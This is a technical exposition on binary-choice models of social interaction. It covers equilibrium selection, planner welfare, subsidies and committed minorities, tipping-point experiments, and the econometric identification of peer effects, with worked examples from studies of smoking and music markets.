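S(m) = −((1 + m)/2)·ln((1 + m)/2) − ((1 − m)/2)·ln((1 − m)/2)

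The first two terms of V are β times the potential of this game, and S reflects how many ways N people can divide to produce the average m. V has peaks at the two stable equilibria and a trough at the unstable one between them. To move from one stable equilibrium to the other, the population has to cross the trough by chance, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N times the trough's depth.

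At K = 1.5 and h = 0, V is 0.808 at the peaks (m = ±0.859) and 0.693 at the even split, so the barrier is about 0.115 per person. The table gives the exponential factor and an estimate of the full waiting time, which is about 11 times that factor. Time is in units of the average interval between one person's revisions.

| Population | Exponential factor | Average wait before changing sides | If people reconsider daily |
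|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 320 | 3,600 | 10 years |
| 100 | e^11.5, or 100,000 | 1.1 million | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 | e^115, or 10^50 | 10^51 | far longer than the age of the universe |

A private advantage for +1 favours the upper equilibrium in the long run. At βh = 0.1, the barrier per person is 0.042 for leaving the lower equilibrium and 0.213 for leaving the upper one. A hundred people who start in the lower equilibrium leave it after about 900 revisions each. A thousand people would need about 10^19 revisions each, so in practice their starting point decides the outcome.

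Waits can be much shorter when people respond only to a few neighbours. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that if these people are arranged on a ring, a change can spread from a small cluster, and the wait need not grow with the population. Bergin and Lipman raised a more basic objection in 1996, that the prediction depends on how errors occur. If people err more often in one state than in another, the right error rates can make any strict equilibrium the stochastically stable one. An analyst therefore needs some evidence about errors and can't just assume that they are rare.

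### Risk dominance and small private doubts

Suppose two firms each choose between a shared platform and their own system. The platform is worth 4 to each firm if both adopt it and nothing to a firm that adopts it alone. A firm's own system is worth 3 whatever the other does. Both adopting and both refusing are equilibria, and both firms prefer the first. But a firm should adopt only if it thinks the other is at least 3/4 likely to adopt. If it thinks the other is equally likely to adopt or refuse, adopting is worth 2 on average and refusing is worth 3.

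Harsanyi and Selten call an equilibrium risk-dominant if it is the better response to such an even belief. In the symmetric ±1 coding, the risk-dominant option is the one favoured by the private payoff h, because the social term vanishes when m = 0. Here J = 1 and h = −0.5 for the platform. In a large population with these payoffs, each member compares 4s with 3, where s is the share on the platform, so the tipping point is 75 per cent. When errors are equally likely everywhere, leaving the platform requires just over a quarter of the population to err at once, while adopting it requires about three quarters, so the stochastically stable outcome is for everyone to stay off the platform, even though that gives the lower payoff.

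In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme reached the same selection without relying on mistaken choices or long waits. Suppose the safe option pays θ instead of 3, and each firm observes θ with a small private error. A firm that sees a value above 4 refuses whatever the other does. A firm that sees a value just below 4 thinks the other is about equally likely to have seen a higher or lower value, so it expects the other to refuse at least about half the time. Adopting is then worth at most about 2, so this firm refuses too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower values, down to 2. Similar reasoning works upward to 2 from values below 0, where adopting is always better. When the errors are tiny, the firms therefore adopt the platform only if θ is below 2. At θ = 3 they both refuse, even though they know the payoffs almost exactly and would each gain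 if both adopted.

Morris and Shin extended the argument to large populations in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). Someone at the cutoff regards every share of participants as equally likely, so she acts as if half of the others will take part. The argument holds only if private information is precise enough relative to public information. A published poll or a market price can give people a common reference point and restore multiple equilibria.

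In *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (2000), Frankel and Pauzner applied shocks that everyone observes to decisions that unfold over time. The relative payoff of two options drifts at random, and people can revise their choices only at random moments. If the payoff can drift far enough to make either option better regardless of what others do, there is only one equilibrium. Anyone who can revise chooses +1 when its relative payoff is above a cutoff, and the cutoff is lower when more people already hold +1. History and current payoffs determine what people expect, so expectations no longer have the independent role they had in Krugman's overlap. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner later showed that as people become able to revise almost immediately, the current shares stop mattering and everyone moves to the risk-dominant option.

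### When the methods disagree

The predictions can differ widely in the platform game. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population already uses the platform. For the deadline version, we use the same cost of effort as before and select the equilibrium with the highest potential, as Cecchin and Delarue's result implies.

| What the analyst assumes | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| People respond to current shares without errors | Everyone uses the platform |
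| Deadline at T = 0.9, vanishing common shocks | 95% use the platform |
| Deadline at T = 1, vanishing common shocks | 21% use the platform |
| Rare, equally likely errors, unlimited time | Almost nobody uses the platform |
| One simultaneous choice, small private doubts about payoffs | Nobody uses the platform |

The prediction for the deadline version changes at about T = 0.92. With a shorter deadline, moving most of the population would take more effort than the potential gains justify, so the initial majority persists. With a longer deadline, the private advantage of the safe option outweighs that effort. In the original deadline game, neither option had a private advantage, so the initial majority always won.

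Some of the disagreement comes from the order in which the analyst takes limits. If the population goes to infinity before time does, it never crosses the barrier and stays where it started. If time goes to infinity first, even a large population spends nearly all its time in the favoured equilibrium. Graber points out that selection principles are not unique either, treats each as a modelling choice, and compares selection by vanishing noise to Selten's "trembling hand", which keeps only equilibria that survive a small chance of every possible mistake. Which equilibrium survives depends on who makes the mistakes and whether everyone makes them at once.

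The choice of model therefore depends on the disturbance the population faces. For a single decision, such as whether to withdraw money from a bank, the global game is the natural model if depositors have private information and no public signal of what the others will do. The finite deadline game suits members of a committee or an industry who can watch one another and know when the decision is due. Long-run stability is a reasonable guide for small groups that have revised a convention many times, but the analyst should first compare the expected wait with the age of the convention. For a large population with settled habits and no expected shock, current shares and the tipping point are usually the better guide.

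In some populations, different regions can be near different equilibria. Feldman, Kim and Palmer (2023), in *The sharp interface limit of an Ising game*, study forward-looking agents who want to match those near them in space. When the interaction is strong enough, the populations with the highest potential consist of regions close to one equilibrium or the other, with narrow boundaries between them. The national adoption rate would then be an average that hardly any region matches.

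## What a planner would choose and how a population can be moved

A population can settle on an outcome that no one would leave on their own, even though most people would be glad to leave it together. Brock and Durlauf judge such outcomes by comparing them with the choice of a social planner, who assigns an option to each person to maximize the total payoff.

### The effect that individuals ignore

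If the payoff is hω + Jωm + ξ(ω), a person who switches from −1 to +1 in a population of N gains 2(h + Jm), apart from any change in her taste term ξ. Her switch also raises m by 2/N, so everyone else at +1 gains 2J/N and everyone at −1 loses the same amount. People at +1 outnumber those at −1 by Nm, so the others gain 2Jm in total. This sum does not shrink as the population grows, because the effect on each person falls at the same rate as the number of people rises.

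An individual has no reason to count this gain to others, but the planner does. The planner moves her to +1 if 2(h + 2Jm) exceeds her taste for −1 over +1, which gives

m = tanh(βh + 2βJm)

With βJ = 0.8 and βh = 0.1, individuals reach m = 0.39, with 70 per cent choosing +1. The planner would choose m = 0.92, with 96 per cent at +1. This would raise the average payoff, including tastes, from 0.78 to 0.94 in units of 1/β.

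The planner's equation can have several solutions even when the individuals' equation has one, because it has 2βJ in place of βJ, and 2βJ is 1.6 here. Another solution has 7 per cent at +1 and an average payoff of 0.76, which is lower than the average payoff without a planner, so an analyst has to compare the payoffs at all the solutions. The doubling also means that, with h = 0, the planner prefers an uneven split once βJ exceeds 0.5. When βJ is between 0.5 and 1, individuals split evenly, although a large majority on either side would give a higher average payoff.

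A payment to each person who chooses +1 can bring individuals to the planner's outcome. It has to equal the gain to others, which is 2Jm at the planner's m, or 1.47/β in this example. The payment must also be permanent here, because without it there is only one equilibrium and the population would drift back to 70 per cent.

### Whose tastes the planner counts

Brock and Durlauf's planner has a random term of its own. It attaches to each complete assignment of options to people, of which there are 2^N, and it is not the sum of those people's tastes. With extreme-value random terms, the probability of an assignment is proportional to exp(β × total payoff without tastes). In a large population, m is then almost certain to be close to the value that maximises

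βhm + βJm² + S(m)

where S(m) again reflects how many assignments produce the average m. Its slope is −artanh(m), so setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives the planner's condition.

It is unclear why a planner's random term should matter for welfare, though it could be read as error in weighing people's interests. When tastes are logistic, the same formula can be derived without it. A planner who respects individual tastes and wants a given share at +1 will pick the people who mind it least. The last person picked prefers −1 by (2/β)artanh(m), and the planner stops when this equals 2(h + 2Jm), which gives m = tanh(β(h + 2Jm)) again. With any other taste distribution F, the two planners follow different conditions. The planner who respects tastes follows m = 2F(h + 2Jm) − 1, while the one with the random term still follows the hyperbolic tangent.

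### The same behaviour and the opposite advice

If the penalty for standing out, −(J/2)(ω − m)², replaces Jωm, one person's switch that raises m by 2/N changes another person's payoff by (2J/N)(ω − m). These changes sum to zero over the whole population because m is the average of the ω's, so the gains to people at +1 cancel the losses to people at −1. The switch therefore has no net external effect, and the planner's condition becomes m = tanh(βh + βJm), the same as the individuals'.

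In the example, this planner would leave the population at 70 per cent, because moving it to 96 per cent would lower the average payoff by 0.11/β. With the proportional payoff, the same move would raise the average by 0.16/β. Since both payoffs predict the same choices, deciding whether to move the population requires evidence on how people value what others do, such as how much students would pay to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus.

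The proportional and penalty forms of the payoff agree more often when a population is stuck in the worse of two stable equilibria. With βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1, moving from the equilibrium at 10 per cent to the one at 95 per cent raises the average payoff by 0.29/β with the proportional form and by 0.17/β with the penalty. The case for moving a population between equilibria therefore depends less on which payoff the analyst chooses than the case for adjusting the size of a majority does.

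### Travellers who cooperate

In Salhab and colleagues' cooperative version of the destination model, agents minimise the group's total cost. Each agent should stay near Z times the group's average position, where Z is a matrix in general and a single number in the cases considered here. Z = 1 means staying near the average itself.

An exact optimum requires comparing every way of assigning agents to destinations, and for 400 agents and two destinations there are about 10^120. Salhab and colleagues instead look for plans such that no single agent could lower the total cost by changing only her own. In a large population, an agent at x then acts as if staying near the group cost her

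(q/2)x² + qLx̄x, with L = Z² − 2Z

For a selfish agent, −Z replaces L. If Z = 1, both equal −1, so any equilibrium among selfish agents also satisfies the cooperative conditions. This is because shifting the average helps some agents exactly as much as it hurts others, which is also why the conformity payoff has no external effect. Cooperation could then affect only which equilibrium the group follows.

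In the paper's simulations, Z = 3.5, so selfish agents try to be 3.5 times as far from the origin as the average, and a majority on one side attracts everyone else. Cooperative agents, by contrast, are pushed away from the average because their L is positive, at 5.25. They keep the average near the origin because a group centred there is already centred on its target, whereas a group centred 2 units away has a target 5 units further out.

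Without a social cost, 82 per cent of the 400 agents go to the right-hand destination in both versions. As the social weight q rises to 45, the minority disappears in the selfish version, while the cooperative group splits more evenly and has a lower cost per agent. The paper's abstract says the majority grows in the cooperative case, but its simulations and the formula for L show the reverse. The proof that these plans approach the true optimum requires L to be zero or positive, so Z must be at most 0 or at least 2, and it does not cover agents who follow the average.

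### Subsidies: large and short or small and long

The earlier population with βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1 is stuck with 10 per cent at +1. If 1/β is €10, +1 is privately worth €2 more than −1. A payment of just over €2.15 per round to everyone at +1 pushes h past the edge of the band and removes the worse equilibrium. Like the car-sharing subsidy, it has to last until the share at +1 passes 40 per cent, the tipping point without the payment. The table assumes myopic people who all revise in every round.

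| Payment per round to each person at +1 | Rounds it must last | Total cost per member of the population |
|---|---|---|
| €3 | 14 | €10.70 |
| €4 | 8 | €8.80 |
| €8 | 3 | €7.70 |

The larger payments are cheaper overall, because a small one keeps paying the same early adopters while the rest move slowly.

### Announcements

An announcement changes what people expect without changing their payoffs. Suppose a city announces that everyone will move to +1 next month. People who believe the announcement expect 95 per cent of the population to be at +1, and 95 per cent of these believers choose it. The others go by current behaviour, and 10 per cent of them choose +1. If just over 35 per cent of the population believes the announcement, the share choosing +1 passes the tipping point and then keeps rising as people respond to the share they observe.

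*Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups were less likely to abandon an unpopular norm when there was a delay between supporting the change and the change itself. A higher critical mass also made change less likely. Communication helped groups choose better norms, but not reliably when it was very uncertain whether the norm would change. A city would therefore do better to announce a near and certain date than a long transition.

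Publicity can also work against change. *Social norm change*, an overview of recent research, notes that some interventions based on messages about norms backfire. One possible reason, based on the model, is that truthfully reporting 10 per cent adoption lowers the expectations of anyone who thought the figure was higher.

Another option is to reduce the penalty for being different. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, put 1,020 people into 54 experimental societies, most of them with 20 members. Participants chose blue or green in random pairs. At first everyone earned more from blue, but their preferences gradually shifted until everyone would have earned more from green. Mismatched pairs paid a penalty that was larger for whoever had the rarer colour. In the model behind the experiment, someone who now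 prefers green switches once a fraction f of the others have, where

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

Here b is her gain from green, p is the maximum penalty, and γ is how many rounds sooner she thinks the change will come if she switches. Someone with γ = 0 switches to green once the share of people choosing it reaches 50 per cent minus half of b/p, which Andreoni and colleagues call the tipping threshold.

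Someone will go first only if her f is zero or less. In one of the cases considered, γ has a mean and standard deviation of 1. About six people in 20 would then go first when the tipping threshold is 30 per cent, two when it is 35 per cent and almost nobody when it is 43 per cent. This is why the model predicts a sudden drop in the chance of change at around 35 per cent. Its predictions were correct for 96 per cent of the societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and stayed with a norm that had become harmful to them.

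### Committed minorities

Suppose a fraction c of the population always chooses +1, whatever the others do, and everyone else responds as before. Consistency then requires

m = c + (1 − c)tanh(βh + βJm)

Solving for c gives

c = (m − tanh(βh + βJm)) / (1 − tanh(βh + βJm))

At the lower stable equilibrium without a minority, c is zero. As m rises from there, c increases to a peak and returns to zero at the tipping point. The height of the peak is the critical minority, because the lower equilibrium disappears when c exceeds it. For h = 0, the results are:

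| βJ | Critical minority | Total share at +1 just before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 24% | 34% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |

The critical minority approaches 50 per cent as βJ grows without limit. At the other extreme, *The emergence of consensus* points out that a single committed agent can lead the population in the Moran process, in which people copy one another at random. Random copying by itself leaves the share choosing +1 unchanged, so a minority has no resistance to overcome.

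At βJ = 1.5, a small private advantage of βh = 0.1 roughly halves the critical minority, from 9 to 4.6 per cent. If βh is −0.1, the critical minority rises to 13 per cent, but a minority of that size can then move the population from the better equilibrium to the worse one. The population stays there even if the minority later gives up. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* extends Granovetter's model to include people who are certain to act, and also finds hysteresis.

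A smaller group can tip the population if it keeps choosing +1 for longer. In the population stuck at 10 per cent, a group that chooses +1 for a single round and then behaves like everyone else must make up a third of the population to get the others past the tipping point. A group that chooses +1 every round can do it in 6 rounds if it makes up 10 per cent of the population, and in 36 rounds if it makes up 5 per cent.

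### The 25 per cent experiment

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of this mechanism, an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was.

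Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began entering a different one and kept to it. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members adopted it. In one pair of groups of equal size, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

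*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes the model that predicted this. Each person uses the name she has seen most often in her last 12 interactions, a rule that predicts about 80 per cent of participants' choices. In simulations of large populations, the new name takes over once the minority exceeds 24.2 per cent.

The consistency condition gives the same figure without a simulation. Let s be the share of the population that uses the new name, and let B(s) be the probability that the new name is the majority among 12 random observations, with ties broken at random. Then s = c + (1 − c)B(s), and the low solution disappears at c = 24.2 per cent. The logistic model has about the same critical minority at βJ = 3. A longer memory makes people respond more sharply to the true majority, so the critical minority rises to about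 40 per cent with a memory of 100 interactions.

The size of the minority needed also depends on payoffs. According to the supplement, less than 10 per cent is enough if people value the new convention twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say that a bias towards the old convention raises the requirement only marginally. The calculation above gives 29 per cent for a slight bias, but about 43 per cent if people value the old convention twice as much as the new one.

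The experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists in this setting and weaker evidence of exactly where it lies. There were only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. A typical trial lasted about 45 rounds, and the model predicts a gradual transition between roughly 20 and 30 per cent over so short a time. The convention was also very new when the confederates challenged it, and nobody was emotionally attached to it. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value.

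*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (Ye, Zino and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with 20 groups of 12, in which computer players that never changed their vote made up 17, 25 or 33 per cent of each group. Everyone could see how the whole group had voted in the previous round. The computer players' option won in 16 of the 20 groups. But participants earned a bonus only if the vote became unanimous, which could happen only on the computer players' option. The incentives therefore favoured the minority much more than in Centola and colleagues' design, so the high success rate doesn't imply that small minorities usually prevail.

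People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose an option if they had chosen it in the last round, and 31 points more likely to switch to an option if everyone else in their group had switched to it. Ye and colleagues built both tendencies into a model and simulated populations of 1,000. A minority larger than 25 per cent of the population always won quickly, while one smaller than 19 per cent did not win within 50,000 rounds. Between those sizes, the result depended on how many people were willing to try the new option early.

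Figures from real markets are hard to compare with these. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth’s climate by 2050* reports that a market or population share of 17 to 20 per cent can be enough for a technology or business solution to become dominant. That share includes ordinary customers who might still switch back, while the 25 per cent in the experiment counts only people who never switch back. Counting everyone who uses the new name, the share in Centola and colleagues' model is about 32 per cent just before the name takes over. New technologies may also be better or cheaper than what they replace, which lowers the share they need.

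## Measuring the strength of social interaction from data

How large a subsidy or a committed minority has to be depends on the interaction strength J, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst sees only that people in the same group tend to act alike. American teenagers, for example, smoke more if more of their friends smoke, and there are at least four possible reasons:

- They live in the same circumstances, perhaps near a shop that sells cigarettes to minors.
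- Smokers make friends with other smokers.
- They respond to their friends' traits. A pupil may get cigarettes from a friend's parents, whether or not the friend smokes.
- They respond to their friends' smoking.

Only the last of these is the social influence that J represents, and only it can create a social multiplier or a tipping point. If smokers just seek each other out, persuading one to stop will not affect the others. *Social interactions in health behaviors and conditions*, a review of this research, reports strong peer effects on outcomes including alcohol use, body weight and teenage pregnancy, but adds that no single technique has overcome all the difficulties.

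### The reflection problem

Charles Manski showed in 1993 that an analyst may be unable to tell a response to peers' traits from a response to their choices, even if shared circumstances and the choice of friends play no part. Let y be the number of cigarettes a pupil smokes a day, and let x be 1 if one of her parents smokes and 0 otherwise. The averages in her group are m and x̄. A linear model is

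y = k + cx + dx̄ + Jm + ε

where d is the effect of peers' traits, J is the effect of their choices and ε is the pupil's own taste. Averaging over the group gives m = k + (c + d)x̄ + Jm, so

m = (k + (c + d)x̄) / (1 − J)

Putting this back into the first equation gives

y = k/(1 − J) + cx + [(d + cJ)/(1 − J)]x̄ + ε

A regression yields three numbers (the constant and the coefficients on x and x̄), but the model has four unknowns. Suppose the coefficients on x and x̄ are both 1. Then J = 0 with d = 1 and J = 0.5 with d = 0 fit the data equally well. A campaign that directly cuts everyone's smoking by one cigarette a day would lower smoking by one cigarette per person per day in the first case and by two in the second. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movement alone which causes which.

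One solution is to find a trait that affects a pupil's own smoking but has no direct effect on her peers' smoking, so that d = 0 for that trait. The ratio of the two coefficients is then J/(1 − J), which gives J = 0.5 in the example. But the analyst has to assume that d is zero, even though its value was in doubt.

Friendship networks offer another solution, because friends of friends are not always friends. If Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Carl, but Ann and Carl have never met, Carl's traits can affect Ann only through what Ben does. Blume and colleagues prove that J can be recovered in almost all linear network models of this kind. However, the analyst must know the network, and people must not have formed it on the basis of the behaviour under study.

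The most direct solution is to change some people's incentives at random. Suppose a programme pays a randomly chosen half of the pupils in each school to smoke less, and the payment by itself reduces their smoking by one cigarette a day. If J = 0.5 and d = 0, the school average falls by one cigarette a day, and the unpaid pupils smoke half a cigarette less. If only peers' traits matter, the unpaid pupils smoke as much as before, because the payments do not change their peers' family backgrounds.

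Some studies look instead at how much group averages vary. Suppose groups of 100 people choose repeatedly between two equally good options, with tastes redrawn each time. The typical deviation from an even split is 5 percentage points without social influence and 7 with influence of βJ = 0.5. Unmeasured differences between groups also increase this variation, however, so high variation on its own is weak evidence of social influence.

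### What a discrete choice adds

The choice between two options has an advantage over the linear model, which Brock and Durlauf were able to exploit. Set β = 1, which only fixes the units of payoff. A person in group g then chooses +1 with a probability that depends on

k + cx + dx̄_g + Jm_g

Everyone in a group has the same x̄ and m, so comparing members with different x identifies c and a constant for the group, k + dx̄_g + Jm_g. Comparing these constants across groups identifies d and J, unless m_g is a linear function of x̄_g, as it is in Manski's model. In the discrete-choice model, m_g cannot be linear in x̄_g over a wide enough range, because m_g stays between −1 and 1 however extreme the group's traits are. Brock and Durlauf's proof assumes that group traits vary without limit.

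How well we can estimate J, the strength of social interaction, depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose everyone in a school has the same value of a trait z, and compare two explanations of the data: z has an effect of 1 and J is zero, or z has an effect of 0.5 and J is 0.5. At z = 0.2, they predict that 59.9 and 59.7 per cent choose +1, a gap no realistic survey could detect. At z = 1.5, they predict 95.3 and 91.1 per cent. The information about J therefore comes mainly from groups with extreme values of z, and it depends on tastes following a logistic distribution far from the middle. With a different distribution, a model without social influence could also predict 91.1 per cent.

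Unobserved differences between groups are a more serious problem than a wrong taste distribution. If each group has its own unmeasured advantage for +1, the analyst can fit the data with any value of J by attributing the rest to that advantage. Blume and colleagues prove that J is then not identified, so even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Following the same groups over time helps if the unmeasured advantage is constant. A pattern reversal, in which the groups whose traits should make +1 more popular choose it less, points to strong interaction unless the unmeasured advantage is smaller in those groups.

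Because of such problems, Blume and colleagues also consider evidence other than regressions. They cite, for example, Young and Burke's work on farm tenancies in Illinois, where contracts cluster around a few simple fractions for dividing the crop, although theory predicts other terms.

### An estimate that always finds a tipping point

Multiple equilibria can help to identify J. If two identical groups have different averages m₁ and m₂, both satisfy artanh(m) = h + Jm, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

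J = (artanh(m₁) − artanh(m₂)) / (m₁ − m₂)

For the earlier population with stable equilibria at 0.894 and −0.801, this returns the correct value of 1.5.

The formula is reliable only if the groups are identical. The slope of artanh(m) is 1/(1 − m²), which is never below 1, so the formula gives a J of at least 1 for any two averages. Gallo, Barra and Contucci (2008), in *Parameter Evaluation of a Simple Mean-Field Model of Social Interaction*, ran into this problem with Italian data on marriages, divorces and suicides. They fitted artanh(m) for each region and year to the same region's m in the same year, and concluded that every interaction strength lay in the range with several equilibria. For religious marriages in 2003–2006, they estimated 1.02 in the north and 1.36 in the south. At the average shares in those years, 1/(1 − m²) is 1.01 and 1.37, so their method would have given nearly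 the same estimates even if couples had not influenced one another.

### Estimation when several outcomes are possible

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate a choice model, searches for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the same parameters allow 10, 40 or 95 per cent of a school to smoke, the model does not assign a single probability to the data. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, compare three ways round this:

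1. For every candidate set of parameters, compute all the equilibria and use the one that fits best.
2. Assume a rule that determines which equilibrium each school reaches, and estimate the rule as well.
3. Take the observed share of smokers as the share that pupils expected, and then estimate the payoffs with an ordinary logistic model.

The third method, which they recommend, works because pupils respond to the average in their own school. Other averages that might have sustained themselves there are irrelevant to their choices. In tests on 20,000 simulated pupils, the first method took more than two and a half hours and the third about half a minute, with similar accuracy. The second was the most accurate when its assumptions were right. But when it wrongly excluded the middle equilibrium, its typical error in J was 0.75, compared with 0.08 for the third method. (The true J was between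 1 and 3.)

### Smoking in American high schools

Bisin and colleagues applied their method to the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a 1994–95 survey that recorded who was friends with whom. They used the 45 high schools with at least 400 pupils. Assuming the same parameters for every school, they estimated an interaction strength for smoking of 0.83 among friends and 0.72 across the school. The estimate for friends implies that a pupil with a 10 per cent chance of smoking when none of her friends smoke would have a 75 per cent chance if all of them did. When they estimated each school separately, friends' influence was positive in every one.

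To find each school's equilibria they used a simpler version, with school-wide influence only but a different J for each school. Of the 41 schools for which they report results, 40 have more than one equilibrium. Three schools illustrate the range:

| School | Estimated J | Actual share of smokers | Share in each equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2%, 99.8% |
| 56 | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4%, 100% |
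| 72 | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

In Bisin and colleagues' model, smoking would be 14.3 percentage points lower on average if every school were in its lowest equilibrium. It would be about 70 points higher if pupils stopped influencing one another altogether, because most pupils do not smoke and their example discourages the rest. (The abstract reports these percentage-point differences as percentages.) Weakening the interaction slightly has opposite effects in different schools. A 3 per cent cut in J raises smoking from 5.9 to 9.1 per cent in school 41 and lowers it from 18.4 to 17.0 per cent in school 56. A 5 per cent cut leaves school 41 with a single equilibrium, in which nearly everyone smokes.

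A good reason to doubt these results is that in 35 of the 40 schools with several equilibria, the actual share of smokers matches the middle equilibrium, which is unstable. At the estimated J, if one extra per cent of the pupils in school 56 took up smoking, about 4 per cent more would follow in the next round, so the share of smokers could not stay near 18 per cent for long. When Bisin and colleagues simulated pupils who respond to current behaviour, the school always ended in the low or the high equilibrium. It is unlikely that 35 schools were all at their tipping points when the survey took place. The predicted fall in smoking in school 56 after a cut in J also comes from the middle equilibrium and has the wrong sign, as the social multiplier does there.

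The estimates of J are a likely source of the trouble. In this version, each school has its own J, but all schools share one constant. Suppose strict supervision keeps smoking low in one school, but the data do not record the supervision. The model can account for the low figure by giving that school a larger J, which strengthens the influence of its non-smoking majority. It must then also assume that pupils privately like smoking a great deal. For school 56, the estimates imply that 99.9 per cent of pupils would smoke without peer influence, ignoring differences between pupils. Bisin and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that their school-wide estimates vary strongly with local poverty and women's employment and may partly reflect fixed differences between schools.

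They also do not account for the possibility that smokers choose one another as friends, although they mention preliminary results in which doing so does not reduce the estimates by much. The evidence for influence among friends is therefore stronger than the evidence for multiple equilibria, but neither is conclusive.

### Comparing behaviours in the same classes

Another way to check for shared circumstances is to compare behaviours that classmates should influence to different degrees. Soetevent and Kooreman (2007), in *A discrete-choice model with social interactions*, studied almost 500 classes in 70 schools. In a class, unlike a large school, each pupil's choice noticeably affects the average, so an equilibrium must list each pupil's choice. With 20 pupils there are about a million possible lists, so they used simulation to estimate the model. In their baseline results, interaction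 is strong for truancy, somewhat weaker for smoking and for owning a mobile phone or a moped, and absent for behaviour that has little to do with school.

Influence among classmates would produce that order. If the method counted any similarity as influence, it should have found interaction in the unrelated behaviour too. But schools also differ in how strictly they check attendance, which would affect truancy more than moped ownership. With about seven classes per school, an analyst can remove such differences by giving each school its own constant and comparing only classes in the same school.

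### Habits and foresight

In data from several periods, habit can be mistaken for social influence. Such data seem to avoid the reflection problem, since this year's choices cannot affect last year's average, but people may repeat their own past choices. Suppose choices are coded as −1 or +1, three quarters of people repeat their last choice, whichever it was, the rest switch, and nobody influences anyone. A group with an average of 0.6 this year will then have an average of 0.3 next year, and one with 0.2 will have 0.1. A regression of people's choices on their group's previous average gives a coefficient of 0.5, all of it due to habit. To avoid this error, the analyst has to follow the same individuals and include each person's own previous choice in the regression.

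The two-step method still applies when people also look ahead. Bisin and colleagues point out that Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) used a similar estimator for dynamic games in which firms decide whether to enter a market. For the earlier discrete-time model with switching costs, the analyst would take the observed path of m as the path people expected, work backwards to compute their values, and choose the parameters that best explain who switched and when. The analyst would not need to compute the other paths the population could have taken. The method assumes that people foresaw the path correctly, which is doubtful for a new technology whose success surprised its own makers.

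### Eight parallel music markets

History happens only once, so an analyst usually can't see what else might have happened. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories by setting up a website where participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site popular with teenagers. One fifth saw only the band and song names. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

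The two experiments each had about 7,200 people, with about 700 in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more from world to world than chance would explain. Because the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song in each world, shares would have differed somewhat even without influence. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and used the average difference between the halves as their benchmark. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment.

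A song's success depended partly on its quality, as measured by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to predict hits because nothing they could know beforehand, including the tastes of the whole audience, fully determines the outcome.

Random assignment rules out shared circumstances and the choice of company as explanations, and participants could not respond to each other's traits because they saw only numbers. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of influence than the smoking data. They do not show why others' choices mattered, since participants may have wanted to like what others liked or treated a high count as a sign of quality. The comparison between the two experiments is also less clear than it seems, because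 putting popular songs at the top makes people more likely to notice them, whatever they think of other people's taste, and because the share of women among participants rose from 36 to 74 per cent between them.

Unpredictable outcomes do not establish that there are several stable equilibria either, since early luck could have a lasting effect without them. A stronger test is to change the starting point. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not sustain itself for the market as a whole.

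### Peaks in births, phones and applause

Without an experiment, the shape of a change may still give some indication of imitation. The test described earlier relates the height of the peak in the speed of change to its width. Imitation near its critical strength should give a power of −2/3, and differences in taste alone a power of −1. Michard and Bouchaud found these powers:

| Data | Estimated power |
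|---|---|
| Fall in birth rates, 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Spread of mobile phones, 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| End of applause, 17 recordings from one Paris concert studio | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the first two figures.) All three are close to −2/3. Michard and Bouchaud admit that no single case is particularly impressive and rely on the agreement among the three. They also tried crime rates in American states, but these rose too similarly across states to allow a comparison.

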